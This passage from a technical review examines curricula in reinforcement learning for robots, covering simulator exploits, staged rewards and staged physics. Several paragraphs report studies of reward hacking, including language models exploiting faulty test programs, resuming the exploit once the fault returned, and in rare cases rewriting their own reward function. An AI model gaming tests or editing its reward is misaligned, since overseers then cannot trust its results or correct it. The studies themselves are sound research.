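With p = 0.000001, this chance is about 10% for 100,000 episodes and nearly 100% for 10 million. To keep it below 5%, training would have to stop after about 51,000 episodes. That limit is hard to keep in simulation, where an engineer running 4,000 robots in parallel reaches 10 million episodes after each robot has completed 2,500.

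The agent may not learn an exploit from using it once, because the update from a single episode is small and later updates can reverse it. But discovering an exploit can still have a lasting effect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes language models that played a series of text games with deliberate loopholes and could keep notes between games. Once a model had started exploiting the games, it tended to do so again. These models reused notes and did not update their weights, so the result does not show how readily a robot policy would repeat an exploit.

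A curriculum can extend the discovery budget by lowering p. An agent that already has a reliable skill spends less time making random movements that could lead it to the exploit. Experiments with language models that write code have measured how much later an exploit appears under such training. The formula is little help in predicting the delay, though, because p is usually unknown. If an engineer sees no exploit in 100,000 test episodes, p could still be as high as 0.00003 at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the exploit would occur about 300 times in 10 million training episodes.

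### Curricula as continuation methods

The worked example compares separate behaviours, but training usually changes a robot's policy in small steps. Continuation methods, a family of numerical optimisation techniques, suit this case better. They solve an easy version of a problem first, then gradually change it into the hard version, using each solution as the starting point for the next. *Reinforcement Learning Curricula as Interpolations between Task Distributions* (Klink, 2023) uses these methods to explain what curricula can and cannot do.

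In Klink's example, an agent takes one action, and the reward plotted against the action has a high peak and a low one. The policy draws its action from a bell curve, and training moves the curve uphill. The peak it reaches depends on where it starts, and the starting points that lead to a given peak are called that peak's basin of attraction. A bonus for random behaviour widens the high peak's basin but also shifts the best policy away from the real peak, and too large a bonus can make the policy mostly random. Klink therefore trains with a moderate bonus first, to bring the policy into the high peak's basin, and then removes the bonus so that training takes the policy to the top. A two-stage scheme that rewards only the task at first and adds the behaviour rewards later relies on the same idea.

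Continuation methods do not guarantee the highest peak. When Klink changes the shape of the reward curve slightly, a similar procedure that starts from a smoothed version of the curve ends on the low peak. If the exploit is the highest peak under the final conditions, a continuation method that works as intended leads the agent to it. A designer who cannot repair the simulator fault needs a policy that settles on the lower peak and stays there. The stages should then start the agent deep inside the basin of the intended behaviour, and exploration in the final stage should be too weak to move it out of that basin.

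When the intended behaviour earns the most reward, the order of tasks can greatly reduce the training needed. *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) proves that a suitable sequence of tasks reduces the training needed to overcome a poor starting policy from exponential in the number of states to polynomial. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent begins with a nearly optimal policy for the first task.

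Agents can sometimes benefit from easier tasks without training on them in a strict order. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (2024) argues that if some curriculum solves a set of tasks with C samples, an agent that trains on all of them without an order needs at most C times the square of the number of tasks. For ten tasks, that is up to 100 times as many samples. The easier tasks help in both cases because the agent uses what it learned on them to explore the harder ones. This argument is about reaching a good policy and does not extend to avoiding exploits. Training on everything at once includes the conditions in which the exploit earns reward, so the agent could find the exploit before it learns to do the task as intended.

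### How early experience shapes later learning

Early training affects later training in the worked example only through the probabilities it produces, but in neural networks it can also affect how well the agent learns afterwards. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience that damages later learning. They let an agent collect 100 data points from a simulated four-legged running task and updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone. The agent then trained normally on almost a million new steps but did not recover.

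In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a new network that started with that agent's recorded experience improved rapidly, so the data was not the problem. Nikishin and colleagues therefore propose resetting part or all of the network at intervals while keeping the recorded data. Across a set of simulated control tasks, this raised the typical score of one standard algorithm from 501 to 656. According to the 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later research has moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and towards measurable changes in the network, such as units that stop responding and weights that grow too large.

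The primacy bias is a loss of the ability to learn. If it stops an agent that learned the intended behaviour first from later learning an exploit, it may also stop the agent from adapting its skill to the final physics. Resets also complicate a curriculum because they erase the policy learned in the first stage. If the recorded data includes high-reward exploit episodes, the new network can learn the exploit from them.

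Bad habits also become harder to undo the longer a model trains on them. Mei and Osband trained an image classifier to give one wrong answer for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then rewarded correct answers for another 10,000. The final error rose steadily with the length of the bad training under ordinary policy gradient, but not under their modified method.

An exploit can also return after it seems to have gone. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a language model on programming problems with a faulty test program that accepted some wrong solutions. After 164 training steps, the model was consistently exploiting the fault in at least a quarter of its answers. At about step 180, when the rate was 40%, they switched to a correct test. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps of correct reward, they restored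 the faulty test, and the rate returned to a quarter within 22 steps. The model had kept its ability to recognise the exploit while the correct test gave no reward for using it. A training stage that blocks an exploit is therefore likely to help more before the agent discovers the exploit than afterwards, although this experiment tested only the later correction.

The early stages of a curriculum can teach exploitation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, describes language models that trained on a series of tasks that became increasingly easy to game. Some of the models later rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, and further training on tasks without gaming did not eliminate it. The review cautions that such a curriculum is artificial, but the result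 is a reason to check easy stages for exploits as carefully as the final task.

### What the worked example leaves out

The example gives every behaviour its own logit, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for many situations. Mei and Osband show how sharing weights can break a result that holds for separate logits. In their counterexample, one parameter sets the probability of an action in two equally likely states. The action earns 10 in one state and loses 100 in the other, so the best setting is never to take it. Ordinary policy gradient reaches that setting, but the strictest version of their method, which ignores all worse-than-average actions, stops at a probability of 1/11. Shared weights can also make an exploit more likely when the agent practises a skill that uses similar movements.

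The example also does not treat exploration separately from the policy. In practice, designers often add noise or a bonus for random behaviour and reduce the noise or bonus over time. If they raise it again when a new stage begins, the agent is more likely to find the exploit.

The table also leaves out forgetting. It assumes that the agent enters the final stage with the skill intact, but a change of physics may make the skill fail. If the skill's success rate drops from 100% to 40%, its average return falls below that of an exploit with a return of 0.5.

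The largest omission may be that an exploit often lies close to the intended behaviour. In the earlier peg example, once a robot can insert the peg properly, a slight tilt may raise the return a little, and more tilt may raise it further. The agent can then drift into the exploit through small adjustments, without a rare accident. In that case the discovery budget gives no protection, and a curriculum that teaches the skill first may bring the agent closer to the exploit.

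### Whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more

A more capable agent may learn the intended skill sooner, but it may also find exploits that a weaker agent would miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine faulty rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the size of the networks and, in some cases, the training time or the precision of the agent's actions and observations. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward while doing worse at the real objective. Performance on the real objective fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the agents passed a certain size.

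In one of the traffic cases, the reward was the average speed of all vehicles, although the aim was to shorten journeys. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck. In the Atari game, when agents were rewarded for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, greater capability did no harm because better flying also raised the real score. Some of these agents still exploited a simulator bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, so it survived without flying.

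Newer results disagree on whether larger models are more prone to exploits, and they come from language models and models that also process images, not from simulated robots. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports greater vulnerability in larger models and in those specialised for programming. Beigi and colleagues observed that larger models trained on a faulty reward began to reason explicitly about the reward and how to satisfy it, which can help a model either cheat or satisfy both the reward and the task. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that larger models exploit less, although its largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still had an exploit rate of 11.9% under the best reward and data.

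In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) also found less exploitation by stronger models. They gave programming agents a set of visible tests and measured how much worse the finished programs did on hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap was smaller for stronger models but never reached zero. It is an imperfect measure of exploitation because honest attempts that fail to generalise also widen it.

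The kind of training may affect exploit rates as much as capability does. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models whose later training was mainly extended reinforcement learning had higher exploit rates than models for which it was one part of a broader process. The latter group's rates were close to zero.

Comparing returns explains some of this disagreement. In the traffic example, stopping the car earned more than merging, so a better optimiser was more likely to do it. In *SpecBench*, a correct program can pass every visible test, so an exploit cannot score higher, and a model that can write the correct program has less to gain from an exploit. Beigi and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because a correct program would also have passed their faulty test. But their main model never solved more than about half of the problems correctly, so on the rest an exploit earned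 more than its attempts at a correct program. For a simulated robot, a larger network or a longer training run can therefore change both how much return the agent gets from the intended skill and how likely it is to discover the exploit, so a curriculum that worked for a smaller agent needs testing again.

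## Staging the reward

If a robot stands still to avoid an energy penalty, the most direct fix is to leave out the penalty until the robot has learned to move. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) turned this idea into a general two-stage method in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*. They present it as a defence against reward hacking, by which they mean collecting behaviour reward without doing the task, for example by staying still to save energy. They did not look for exploits of the simulated physics in their experiments.

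### The two-stage method

The engineer sorts every reward term into one of two groups. The task reward includes anything that helps the agent learn the task, such as a bonus for progress. The behaviour reward describes how the agent should move. The agent trains on a weighted sum of the two:

r = (1 − w) · r_task + w · r_behaviour

In the first stage w is 0, so only the task counts. In the second stage w rises to the engineer's chosen target, which must be less than 1.

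The target weight determines which behaviour earns the most at the end of training. Suppose a robot arm can complete a task gently, earning a task reward of 0.9 and a behaviour reward of −0.2, or violently, earning 1.0 and −0.8. If it stays still, both rewards are 0.

| w | Gentle | Violent | Still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.075 | −0.35 | 0 |
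| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.62 | 0 |

Gentle motion earns the most only when the weight w is between about 0.14 and 0.82. In that range staging can help, because the agent only needs a way to find the gentle motion. At a lower weight, the second stage gives the agent no reason to stop moving violently. At a higher weight, staying still earns the most, so staging can at best delay it.

Freitag and colleagues added the method to two widely used learning algorithms, SAC and TD3. Both train an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates the return that will follow. Both learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps.

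### Three switching rules

The *actor-fit* rule starts the second stage once the critic's estimate of the return has stayed above 50 for 20,000 steps. The *reward-threshold* rule starts it when the average task reward over the last 1,000 steps reaches 0.5. In the control tasks for which the team chose these values, the task reward is at most 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum return is therefore about 100, so each threshold is about half its maximum and the two are nearly equivalent. However, the actor-fit rule depends on an estimate, and a critic that overestimates the return would start the second stage early.

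Both thresholds need adjusting for each new task, so Freitag and colleagues prefer a *convergence* rule. It fits a line to the last 75 measurements of the smoothed task reward, using outlier-resistant regression, and starts the second stage when the slope stays below 0.001. The task reward must also exceed 1.5 times what a random policy earned in the first 10,000 steps. This requirement keeps the rule from triggering before learning has begun, but it fails if the random policy's reward is negative, because the threshold is then lower than that reward. The task reward can also plateau before the agent has learned the skill.

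The team compared the three rules with fixed switches at 250,000, 500,000 and 1 million steps, training SAC for 2 million steps on five tasks. Only the switch at 250,000 steps did noticeably worse, and even that beat training on the full reward from the start. The first stage therefore has to be long enough for the agent to learn the task, but after that the exact timing of the switch matters little. The actor-fit and reward-threshold rules gave the highest task reward, partly because they never triggered the switch on the swimming-fish task, so the agent could score well there without having to meet the behaviour requirements.

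### Annealing and stored experience

A sudden change of reward makes the critic's estimates wrong, which could destabilise the policy. Freitag and colleagues therefore compared changing w instantly with changing it gradually, along a straight line or a cosine curve, over 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps. The differences were small, though longer transitions did slightly better. They changed w along a straight line over 200,000 steps for their main results.

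The replay buffer stores the task reward and the behaviour reward of each step separately. When the algorithm draws an old step, it recomputes the total with the current w, so the critic never learns from totals based on an outdated weight. Because the buffer records the behaviour reward from the first stage, an engineer can also plot it to see how violent the motion is before any penalty applies. Only off-policy algorithms, which can learn from data collected by earlier policies, can reuse experience in this way, which rules out on-policy algorithms such as PPO.

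It is unclear how much the stored experience contributes. According to the paper's abstract, reusing it is critical for stability. But when the team emptied the buffer at the switch, training became less steady and ended at a similar level. Resetting the networks caused a temporary drop. This test covered two tasks with two random seeds each. Because w changed slowly, the emptied buffer also had time to refill with steps from a policy that still focused on the task.

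In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier version of the method that changed the reward instantly. They found that resetting the networks lowered performance substantially, while emptying the buffer had little effect. They used TD3 for this test and SAC for the later one, which may explain the difference. In both papers, the agent reached similar final performance without its old data, so the policy learned in the first stage is the more likely source of the benefit.

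### Results in simulation

Freitag and colleagues tested the 2026 version on 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, and on four robot-arm tasks from the simulator ManiSkill3. They also tested it on a mobile robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The behaviour reward penalised large actions in the control tasks. In the arm tasks it penalised effort, abrupt commands and sudden changes in joint velocity. The mobile robot earned behaviour reward for driving smoothly at a set speed and was meant to stay near a planned path. The baseline agents trained on the full reward from the start, and the researchers ran every setting with three random seeds.

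| Tasks | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control, w = 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| DeepMind Control, w = 0.5 | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| ManiSkill3, w = 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot, average over w = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |

The largest gains came on tasks such as finger-spin, in which a simulated finger must keep an object spinning. The baseline did not learn this task. With SAC, it earned an average full reward of 0.44, while the agent trained in two stages earned 0.83. Because the intended behaviour earned far more under the final reward, the baseline was in a local optimum, which the curriculum helped the agent escape.

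On some other tasks, the baseline earned the higher full reward. With TD3 on the fish task, it averaged 0.51 against 0.38 for the curriculum, although the curriculum's results varied widely between seeds. Freitag and colleagues say that this happens mostly where agents earn little task reward and the baseline exploits the behaviour terms instead. In such cases, an agent may earn more full reward by neglecting the task.

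The results for different target weights show the same limit. On the ManiSkill3 tasks, the curriculum agents succeeded almost every time at w = 0.25 and less often at 0.5, though still more often than the baselines. At 0.75, every method almost always failed. The first stage is the same for every target weight, so the curriculum agents had presumably learned these tasks before the second stage removed the skill. They probably lost it because doing nothing earned more reward than doing the task, as in the last row of the worked example. If so, the engineer has to lower the target weight.

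### When the reward pays for delay

The weighting itself can create a faulty reward, as it did for the mobile robot. Freitag and colleagues gave the robot 10 points for reaching the goal and kept this bonus outside the weighted sum. When they moved it into the task reward, a weight of 0.5 cut it to 5 points. The SAC agent could then gain more from the behaviour terms alone than from reaching the goal.

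The corrected version still gives the robot some incentive to delay, because the episode ends when it reaches the goal. At w = 0.5, a robot that drives smoothly at the right speed earns about 0.5 points per step from those two terms, so ten extra steps are worth as much as a goal reward of 5, ignoring discounting. Consistent with this, TD3 baseline agents took smaller actions and had slightly longer episodes than agents trained in two stages. They also earned slightly more reward on average, with equal or lower success.

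The team had made the behaviour terms positive because a robot that is penalised at every step can lose less reward by crashing at once than by continuing. A useful check before training is to calculate the return that finishing the task, delaying and ending the episode early would each earn at the final weights. Finishing should earn the most by a clear margin.

### Gradual weights on real robots

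Neither version of the two-stage method has results from a physical robot. Better evidence of that kind comes from Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, who trained walking policies in simulation and ran them on a real ANYmal robot. Low penalties on joint torque and speed produced unnatural motion, and high penalties produced a robot that stood still. They therefore multiplied each cost that was not part of the task by a factor k, which started at 0.3 and grew after every training iteration:

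k_{j+1} = (k_j)^0.997

Under this rule, k passes 0.5 after about 184 iterations and 0.9 after about 810, and keeps approaching 1. k scaled the penalties for torque, joint speed, foot slip, foot clearance, body tilt and abrupt changes in torque. The penalty for missing the commanded velocity had its full weight throughout. Hwangbo and colleagues suggest watching the first hundred iterations and lowering the starting value of k if the robot tends to stand still.

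Unlike the two-stage method, this schedule never sets the behaviour costs to zero, so it always penalises violent motion. It also differs in depending only on the number of iterations, so it needs no switching rule but does not adjust to whether the robot can walk yet.

The physical robot followed random commands for five minutes without a failure. It averaged 8.23 newton-metres of torque, compared with 11.7 for the best earlier controller given the same commands, so its final motion was not violent. The team's comparisons don't show how much the curriculum contributed to these results, because they varied the motor model and always kept the rising costs.

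*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control in High-Dexterity Assembly Tasks* (Leyendecker, Schmitz and colleagues, 2022) applied a reward curriculum to a car-assembly task in which several parts touch and the robot has to control its force. According to Freitag and colleagues, Leyendecker's team raised the constraint weights as the agent became more successful at the task, having found that training directly on the full reward was very sensitive to individual weights. The team trained the controller entirely in simulation and then ran it on an industrial setup. They also used domain randomisation, so the successful transfer cannot be attributed to staging alone.

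### What an unpenalised first stage can teach

While w is 0, the reward does not discourage violent or rapidly oscillating motion. An agent may learn to complete the task by striking an object repeatedly until the simulator mishandles the contact, or by sending commands that no real motor could follow, as with the robotic fish described earlier. The second stage then has to remove behavior that the first stage rewarded.

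Whether it can do so depends on the final weight. In the worked example, moving gently costs 0.1 of task reward and saves 0.6 of behaviour penalty. In general, gentle motion earns more than violent motion when

w / (1 − w) > (task reward lost) / (behaviour reward gained)

An exploit that greatly improves task success is therefore hard to remove this way. Penalties on effort and jerk also would not discourage exploits that involve no violent motion. For example, a gripper can rest its fingers inside a block smoothly and with little effort.

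Even if gentle motion earns the most, the agent may not find it. In the example, violent motion earns less than staying still once w exceeds about 0.56. If w jumps past that value, the agent may find it easier to increase its reward by giving up the task than by refining its movement. Raising w slowly gives the agent time to become gentler while attempting the task still earns more than staying still. The 2024 paper on the two-stage method reported a related problem, in which some policies that had succeeded in the first stage deteriorated in the second.

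The published results only partly test whether the second stage removes such habits. Freitag and colleagues report success rates and rewards, which do not show whether a motion would work on a real robot or only in the simulator. On the mobile robot, TD3 agents trained in two stages still took larger actions after the second stage than the baseline agents, which faced the penalties from the start. Large actions are not necessarily exploits, however, and the two-stage agents reached the goal at least as often.

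The ANYmal experiments include a more direct warning, because rising penalties on torque, joint speed and abrupt changes did not make up for a wrong motor model. Hwangbo and colleagues used a neural network to model the robot's motors and trained it on less than four minutes of data from the real ones. They then repeated the policy training, with the same procedure and penalties, using two simpler models: one that assumed ideal motors and a hand-built one that they had tuned for more than a week. On the real robot, both resulting policies shook the limbs violently and fell before completing a step, probably because the models did not represent delays properly. The experiment does not test whether a second stage removes a habit learned in the first, but it is a strong reason to repair the simulator before relying on behaviour penalties.

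A designer can reduce the risk by starting the behaviour penalties at a small weight instead of zero. The real limits on motor torque, speed and response time belong in the simulator, where no reward weight can override them. The designer can also save the policy at the end of the first stage and log its joint accelerations, contact overlap and time spent at maximum torque. If these measures have barely changed by the end of the second stage, the penalties have not removed the habit.

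### Rewarding each part of a task in turn

Staged rewards can also discourage shortcuts in tasks with several steps. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, An, De Vincenti and colleagues (2025) trained one-armed, four-legged robots to pick up a box, carry it to a target and put it down. They note that without a fixed sequence of steps, agents tend to find shortcuts such as kicking the object to its destination. A kick would move a real box too, so this shortcut exploits the reward rather than the simulator's physics.

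Their reward for a training episode is

R = R_fixed + Σ_j ρ_j r_j

R_fixed covers requirements that always apply, such as avoiding collisions and limiting the robot's actions. Each r_j belongs to one of seven stages, from approaching the box to releasing it. When an episode ends in a given stage, the program multiplies the weights ρ_j of that stage's rewards by a constant and divides the other weights by the same constant, within set limits. If the robot keeps failing to lift the box, the reward for lifting grows until the robot succeeds. The behaviour terms, by contrast, apply from the beginning.

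A single robot completed 93.6% of 500 trials in simulation and 8 of 9 on hardware. An and colleagues did not count kicks or other shortcuts, so these figures show that the robots learned the task but not how much the staging reduced exploitation.

Stage rewards can introduce new exploits. When two robots had to lower a box together, the best available strategy was sometimes to avoid progressing and keep collecting the reward for the previous stage. The adaptive weights countered this by increasing the reward for reaching the next stage. In a simpler test, a variant that reduced the rewards of completed stages to a minimum barely progressed, because moving on meant giving up rewards the agent could already earn.

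In the experiments, a habit learned early also persisted. An and colleagues compared their method with one that trains a separate policy for each stage. The separate policies succeeded nearly as often, at 91.2%, but the robots carried the box with the arm stretched out sideways, which put their balance at risk. The lifting policy had learned this posture without having to walk with the load, and later training did not correct it.

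### The negative result on trucks

Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found no particular advantage in a reward curriculum. Chehreghani also co-developed the two-stage method, and the papers on that method describe reward curricula as largely ineffective in the truck experiment. The details of that experiment make the two findings easier to reconcile.

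The agent drove a simulated truck for 2,200 metres along a highway with 15 cars. It chose lane changes, speeds and following distances, which separate controllers carried out. The reward was in euros. The driver cost 50 euros an hour and electricity 0.50 euros per kilowatt-hour. A collision, a near collision or leaving the road cost 1,000 euros, and arriving earned 2.78 euros.

For the first 700,000 steps, the reward included only the accident penalties and the driver's wages. The team added the electricity cost for the next 500,000 steps and the payment for arriving for the last 500,000. Other agents trained on the full reward for all 1.7 million steps. In a second version, the team divided wages and electricity cost by the distance covered in each step. The table shows how often the truck reached its destination, averaged over five trained models.

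| Costs | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | No curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 44.80% | 10.35% | 7.15% | 2.50% |
| Divided by distance | 57.45% | 49.15% | 73.50% | 73.25% |

With unadjusted costs, most trucks crawled until the episode ended at 500 steps. Adding the electricity cost in stage 2 cut the average speed from 11.4 to 3.8 metres per second, and the later reward for arriving did not reverse this. Dividing the costs by distance removed most of the saving from slow driving and helped agents with and without a curriculum about equally.

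The order in which the rewards were introduced may explain the disagreement. Freitag and colleagues began with the task reward, while Pathare and colleagues added the payment for arriving last, when the agent had already learned to save energy by crawling. The order was only partly reversed, though, because arriving ended the episode and stopped the driver's wages, which gave the agent some reason to arrive from the start. After stage 1, in which arriving earned nothing directly, nearly half the trucks arrived. The stages also had fixed lengths, and the electricity cost was added while most journeys were still failing.

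The size of the rewards mattered more than their order. In another experiment without a curriculum, Pathare and colleagues multiplied the payment for arriving by 36, and the truck then reached its destination in 98.8% of episodes. Its average running cost was 3.58 euros, against 6.88 for a crawling truck trained with the original payment. After discounting, the original reward gave the agent little incentive to arrive. Leaving accidents aside, arriving was worth about 6 euros more than crawling, but the study's discount factor of 0.99 per step shrinks that advantage to less than 0.20 euros if costs are spread evenly over each journey. An accident costs 1,000 euros. An agent could easily miss such a small incentive in any order of training, so crawling may not be a local optimum that a curriculum could fix.

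No agent in the truck experiment started with the task, so the experiment is weak evidence against that order. It is better evidence that engineers should check the scale of the reward terms before they design any stages.

### Choosing the order

The best comparative evidence supports starting with the task reward, and comes mainly from simulated tests of the two-stage method. This order suits an agent that stands still or gives up under the full reward, as long as the intended behaviour earns more than either of these at the final weights. The drawback is an early period in which violent motion is not penalised. This matters most in tasks with many contacts, where simulators are least reliable.

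Starting with the constraints might help prevent exploits, because an agent that has learned to move gently is less likely to stumble on an exploit that requires violent motion. Little evidence supports this order, however. The trucks learned to crawl, and when the penalty applied from the start, the in-hand rotation policy described earlier learned only to hold its object still. If a designer begins with constraints, the first stage needs some reward that discourages inactivity, as the driver's wages did for the truck.

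Training on both together is the simplest option and avoids changing the reward halfway through. It can be enough when the terms are well scaled, as with the truck, which reached a 98.8% success rate. It fails when the behaviour penalties discourage exploration that the task requires, as they did for the baseline on finger-spin.

A schedule like the one for ANYmal is a reasonable starting point for a simulator with known contact faults. It gives the task full weight and the behaviour costs a reduced weight from the first step. If the agent still does not move, the designer can lower the weight on those costs further, to zero if necessary. An interpenetration filter like IndustReal's can run alongside this schedule.

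## Staging the physics

A designer can change the simulated world instead of the reward. Training starts with soft contacts, weak gravity, high friction or an outside force that helps the robot, and the physics becomes more realistic as the robot improves. This makes the early task much easier, but each relaxation is a deliberate simulator error that the agent can come to depend on.

### Why forgiving physics makes early learning easier

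With stiff contact, a fingertip that stops 1 mm short of a block has no effect on it, and one that goes 1 mm too far may knock it away. An agent early in training therefore learns little from most attempts. *Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that solid surfaces also hinder exploration. In one of its tasks, a robot arm had to pick up a box that lay flat and was too wide for its gripper. The arm had to push the box to the edge of the table and grip it from the side. An agent trained without help kept its gripper at the centre of the box and never lifted it, because staying there minimised the distance that its reward penalised.

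In long tasks, early mistakes can also keep a policy from reaching the later steps. *DexMachina* (Mandi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of robot hands to reproduce recorded human movements, such as lifting a box and opening its lid in mid-air. Once the box is in the air, most actions an untrained policy tries will drop it and end the episode, so the policy gets little practice at opening the lid.

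A curriculum can help with both of these local optima, but the agent may learn habits that suit only the relaxed physics. It may squeeze a soft block until its fingers sink in, or hold a weightless one with a grip too weak for real gravity. These habits should stop earning reward once the physics becomes stricter, but the agent then has to unlearn them.

### QuasiSim's ten simulators

*Parameterized Quasi-Physical Simulators for Dexterous Manipulations Transfer* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes QuasiSim, which stages the physics in unusual detail. QuasiSim takes a recording of a human hand moving an object and searches for motor commands that make a simulated robot hand move the object in the same way. This produces a control trajectory for that one recording, not a general policy that could handle a new object.

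The method uses a simulator with adjustable parameters. One relaxation turns the rigid hand into a cloud of points attached to its links. Point i, with mass m_i and acceleration ẍ_i, moves according to

m_i ẍ_i = J_i u + α f_i + α a_i

Here u is the set of joint forces, J_i converts them into a push on the point, f_i is the outside force on the point, and a_i is an extra force that the optimiser can apply directly to the point. When α is 0.1, the hand can deform, and these extra forces can move its surface. When α is 0, only the joints can move the hand.

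The other relaxation lets the hand push the object before touching it. The simulator applies a contact force whenever a point on the hand comes within a distance d^c of the object. If the point is at distance s from the surface and d = d^c − s, the force is

f = k_n d − k_d d ḋ

where k_n is the stiffness of the contact, k_d is its damping and ḋ is the rate at which d changes. When d^c is 10 cm, the force builds up smoothly as the hand approaches, so the optimiser can tell which changes to the commands would help. When d^c is zero, the hand has to overlap the object slightly to push it. The table shows six of the ten simulators.

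| Simulator | α | Contact distance d^c | Contact stiffness k_n | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 cm | 40,000 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 10 cm | 40,000 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 cm | 200,000 | No |
| 8 | 0 | 1 cm | 400,000 | No |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 4,000,000 | No |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 4,000,000 | Yes |

In the first nine simulators, QuasiSim alternates between optimising the commands and estimating unknown properties such as the object's mass. Optimisation in each simulator starts from the commands found in the previous one, as in the continuation methods described earlier. The steps between simulators are uneven, with the stiffness rising tenfold and the remaining force at a distance disappearing between simulators 8 and 9.

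Simulator 10 adds neural networks that predict the contact forces the formula misses. A standard engine, either Bullet or Isaac Gym, stands in for the real world. QuasiSim runs the commands in that engine, trains the networks to reproduce the results, improves the commands in the corrected simulator, and repeats. When it carries out the movement, it also re-optimises the next few commands at every step. The networks have a lot to correct because the formula's friction coefficient stays at 10 throughout, far higher than that of an ordinary robot fingertip.

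### What the sequence added

Liu and colleagues tested QuasiSim on 51 recordings of people handling objects and tools. A run succeeded if its errors in object rotation, object position and hand position all stayed below set limits. The strictest limits were 10 degrees for rotation and 10 cm for each position. The version without a curriculum began with the stiffest contact, and another version skipped three of the intermediate simulators. The team also put a reinforcement-learning method based on D-Grasp through the same curriculum. These are the results in Bullet:

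| Method | Rotation error | Success, strictest limits | Success, loosest limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuasiSim, no curriculum | 42.4° | 0% | 29.4% |
| QuasiSim, seven simulators | 29.6° | 11.8% | 51.0% |
| QuasiSim, ten simulators | 24.2° | 27.5% | 58.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no curriculum | 44.5° | 0% | 15.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, ten simulators | 33.9° | 7.8% | 37.3% |

The curriculum doubled QuasiSim's success rate under the loosest limits, and smaller steps between simulators helped. Some of the gain may come from extra optimisation, since the contact stages alone take about 22 hours for a 60-frame recording. The last two rows are most relevant to agents that learn a policy. In Isaac Gym, the reinforcement-learning method improved from 7.8% to 31.4% under the loosest limits.

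When Liu and colleagues removed the final correction, the networks that adapt the simulator to Bullet, success under the loosest limits fell from 58.8% to 41.2%. Commands that worked in the stiffest hand-written simulator therefore often still failed in Bullet, the target engine.

None of these measures counts exploits. A trajectory that tracked the recording by pressing a finger into the object in Bullet would still be scored as a success. A small hardware test provides some independent evidence. The team ran 12 movements that had tracked well in simulation on a real Allegro hand. QuasiSim's commands completed 8 without dropping the object, and commands from the reinforcement-learning method without a curriculum completed 4. So good tracking in simulation did not guarantee success on the real hand, even after the full curriculum.

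### Starting with weak gravity and high friction

QuasiSim needs a custom simulator, whereas *ManipTrans* (2025) applies the same idea to a policy in Isaac Gym by changing only gravity, friction and the tolerances for ending an episode. Training starts without gravity and with high friction, so the hands can grip firmly from the beginning. Learning to turn a computer mouse in the hand, a 60-frame movement, took about 15 minutes, compared with roughly 40 hours for QuasiSim.

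The paper's ablations cover precise two-handed tasks such as putting the cap on a pen. Relaxing gravity and friction early in training made learning faster and raised the final success rate. The curriculum also relaxes the tolerances for how far the object can be from its recorded pose before an episode ends. The limits are 6 cm or 90 degrees at first, and 2 cm or 30 degrees by the end. These tolerances seem to have mattered more than the physics, because training could fail to converge if they weren't relaxed early on.

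Several dexterous-hand projects from 2026 use similar schedules. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) raises gravity from zero to its full value over the first 32,000 simulation frames. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the same increase over 130,000 steps, then starts pushing the robot and the object at random. *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking* (2026) adopts *ManipTrans*'s combination of low gravity and high friction.

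Evidence that such schedules help is mixed. Mandi and colleagues rebuilt the *ManipTrans* curriculum in the Genesis simulator, raising gravity from zero and lowering friction from 4.0 to 1.0. They found no clear improvement over training without a curriculum. The policy earned a high task reward at first, but its performance dropped as gravity rose and friction fell, and it did not recover, as one would expect if it had learned to depend on the easy physics.

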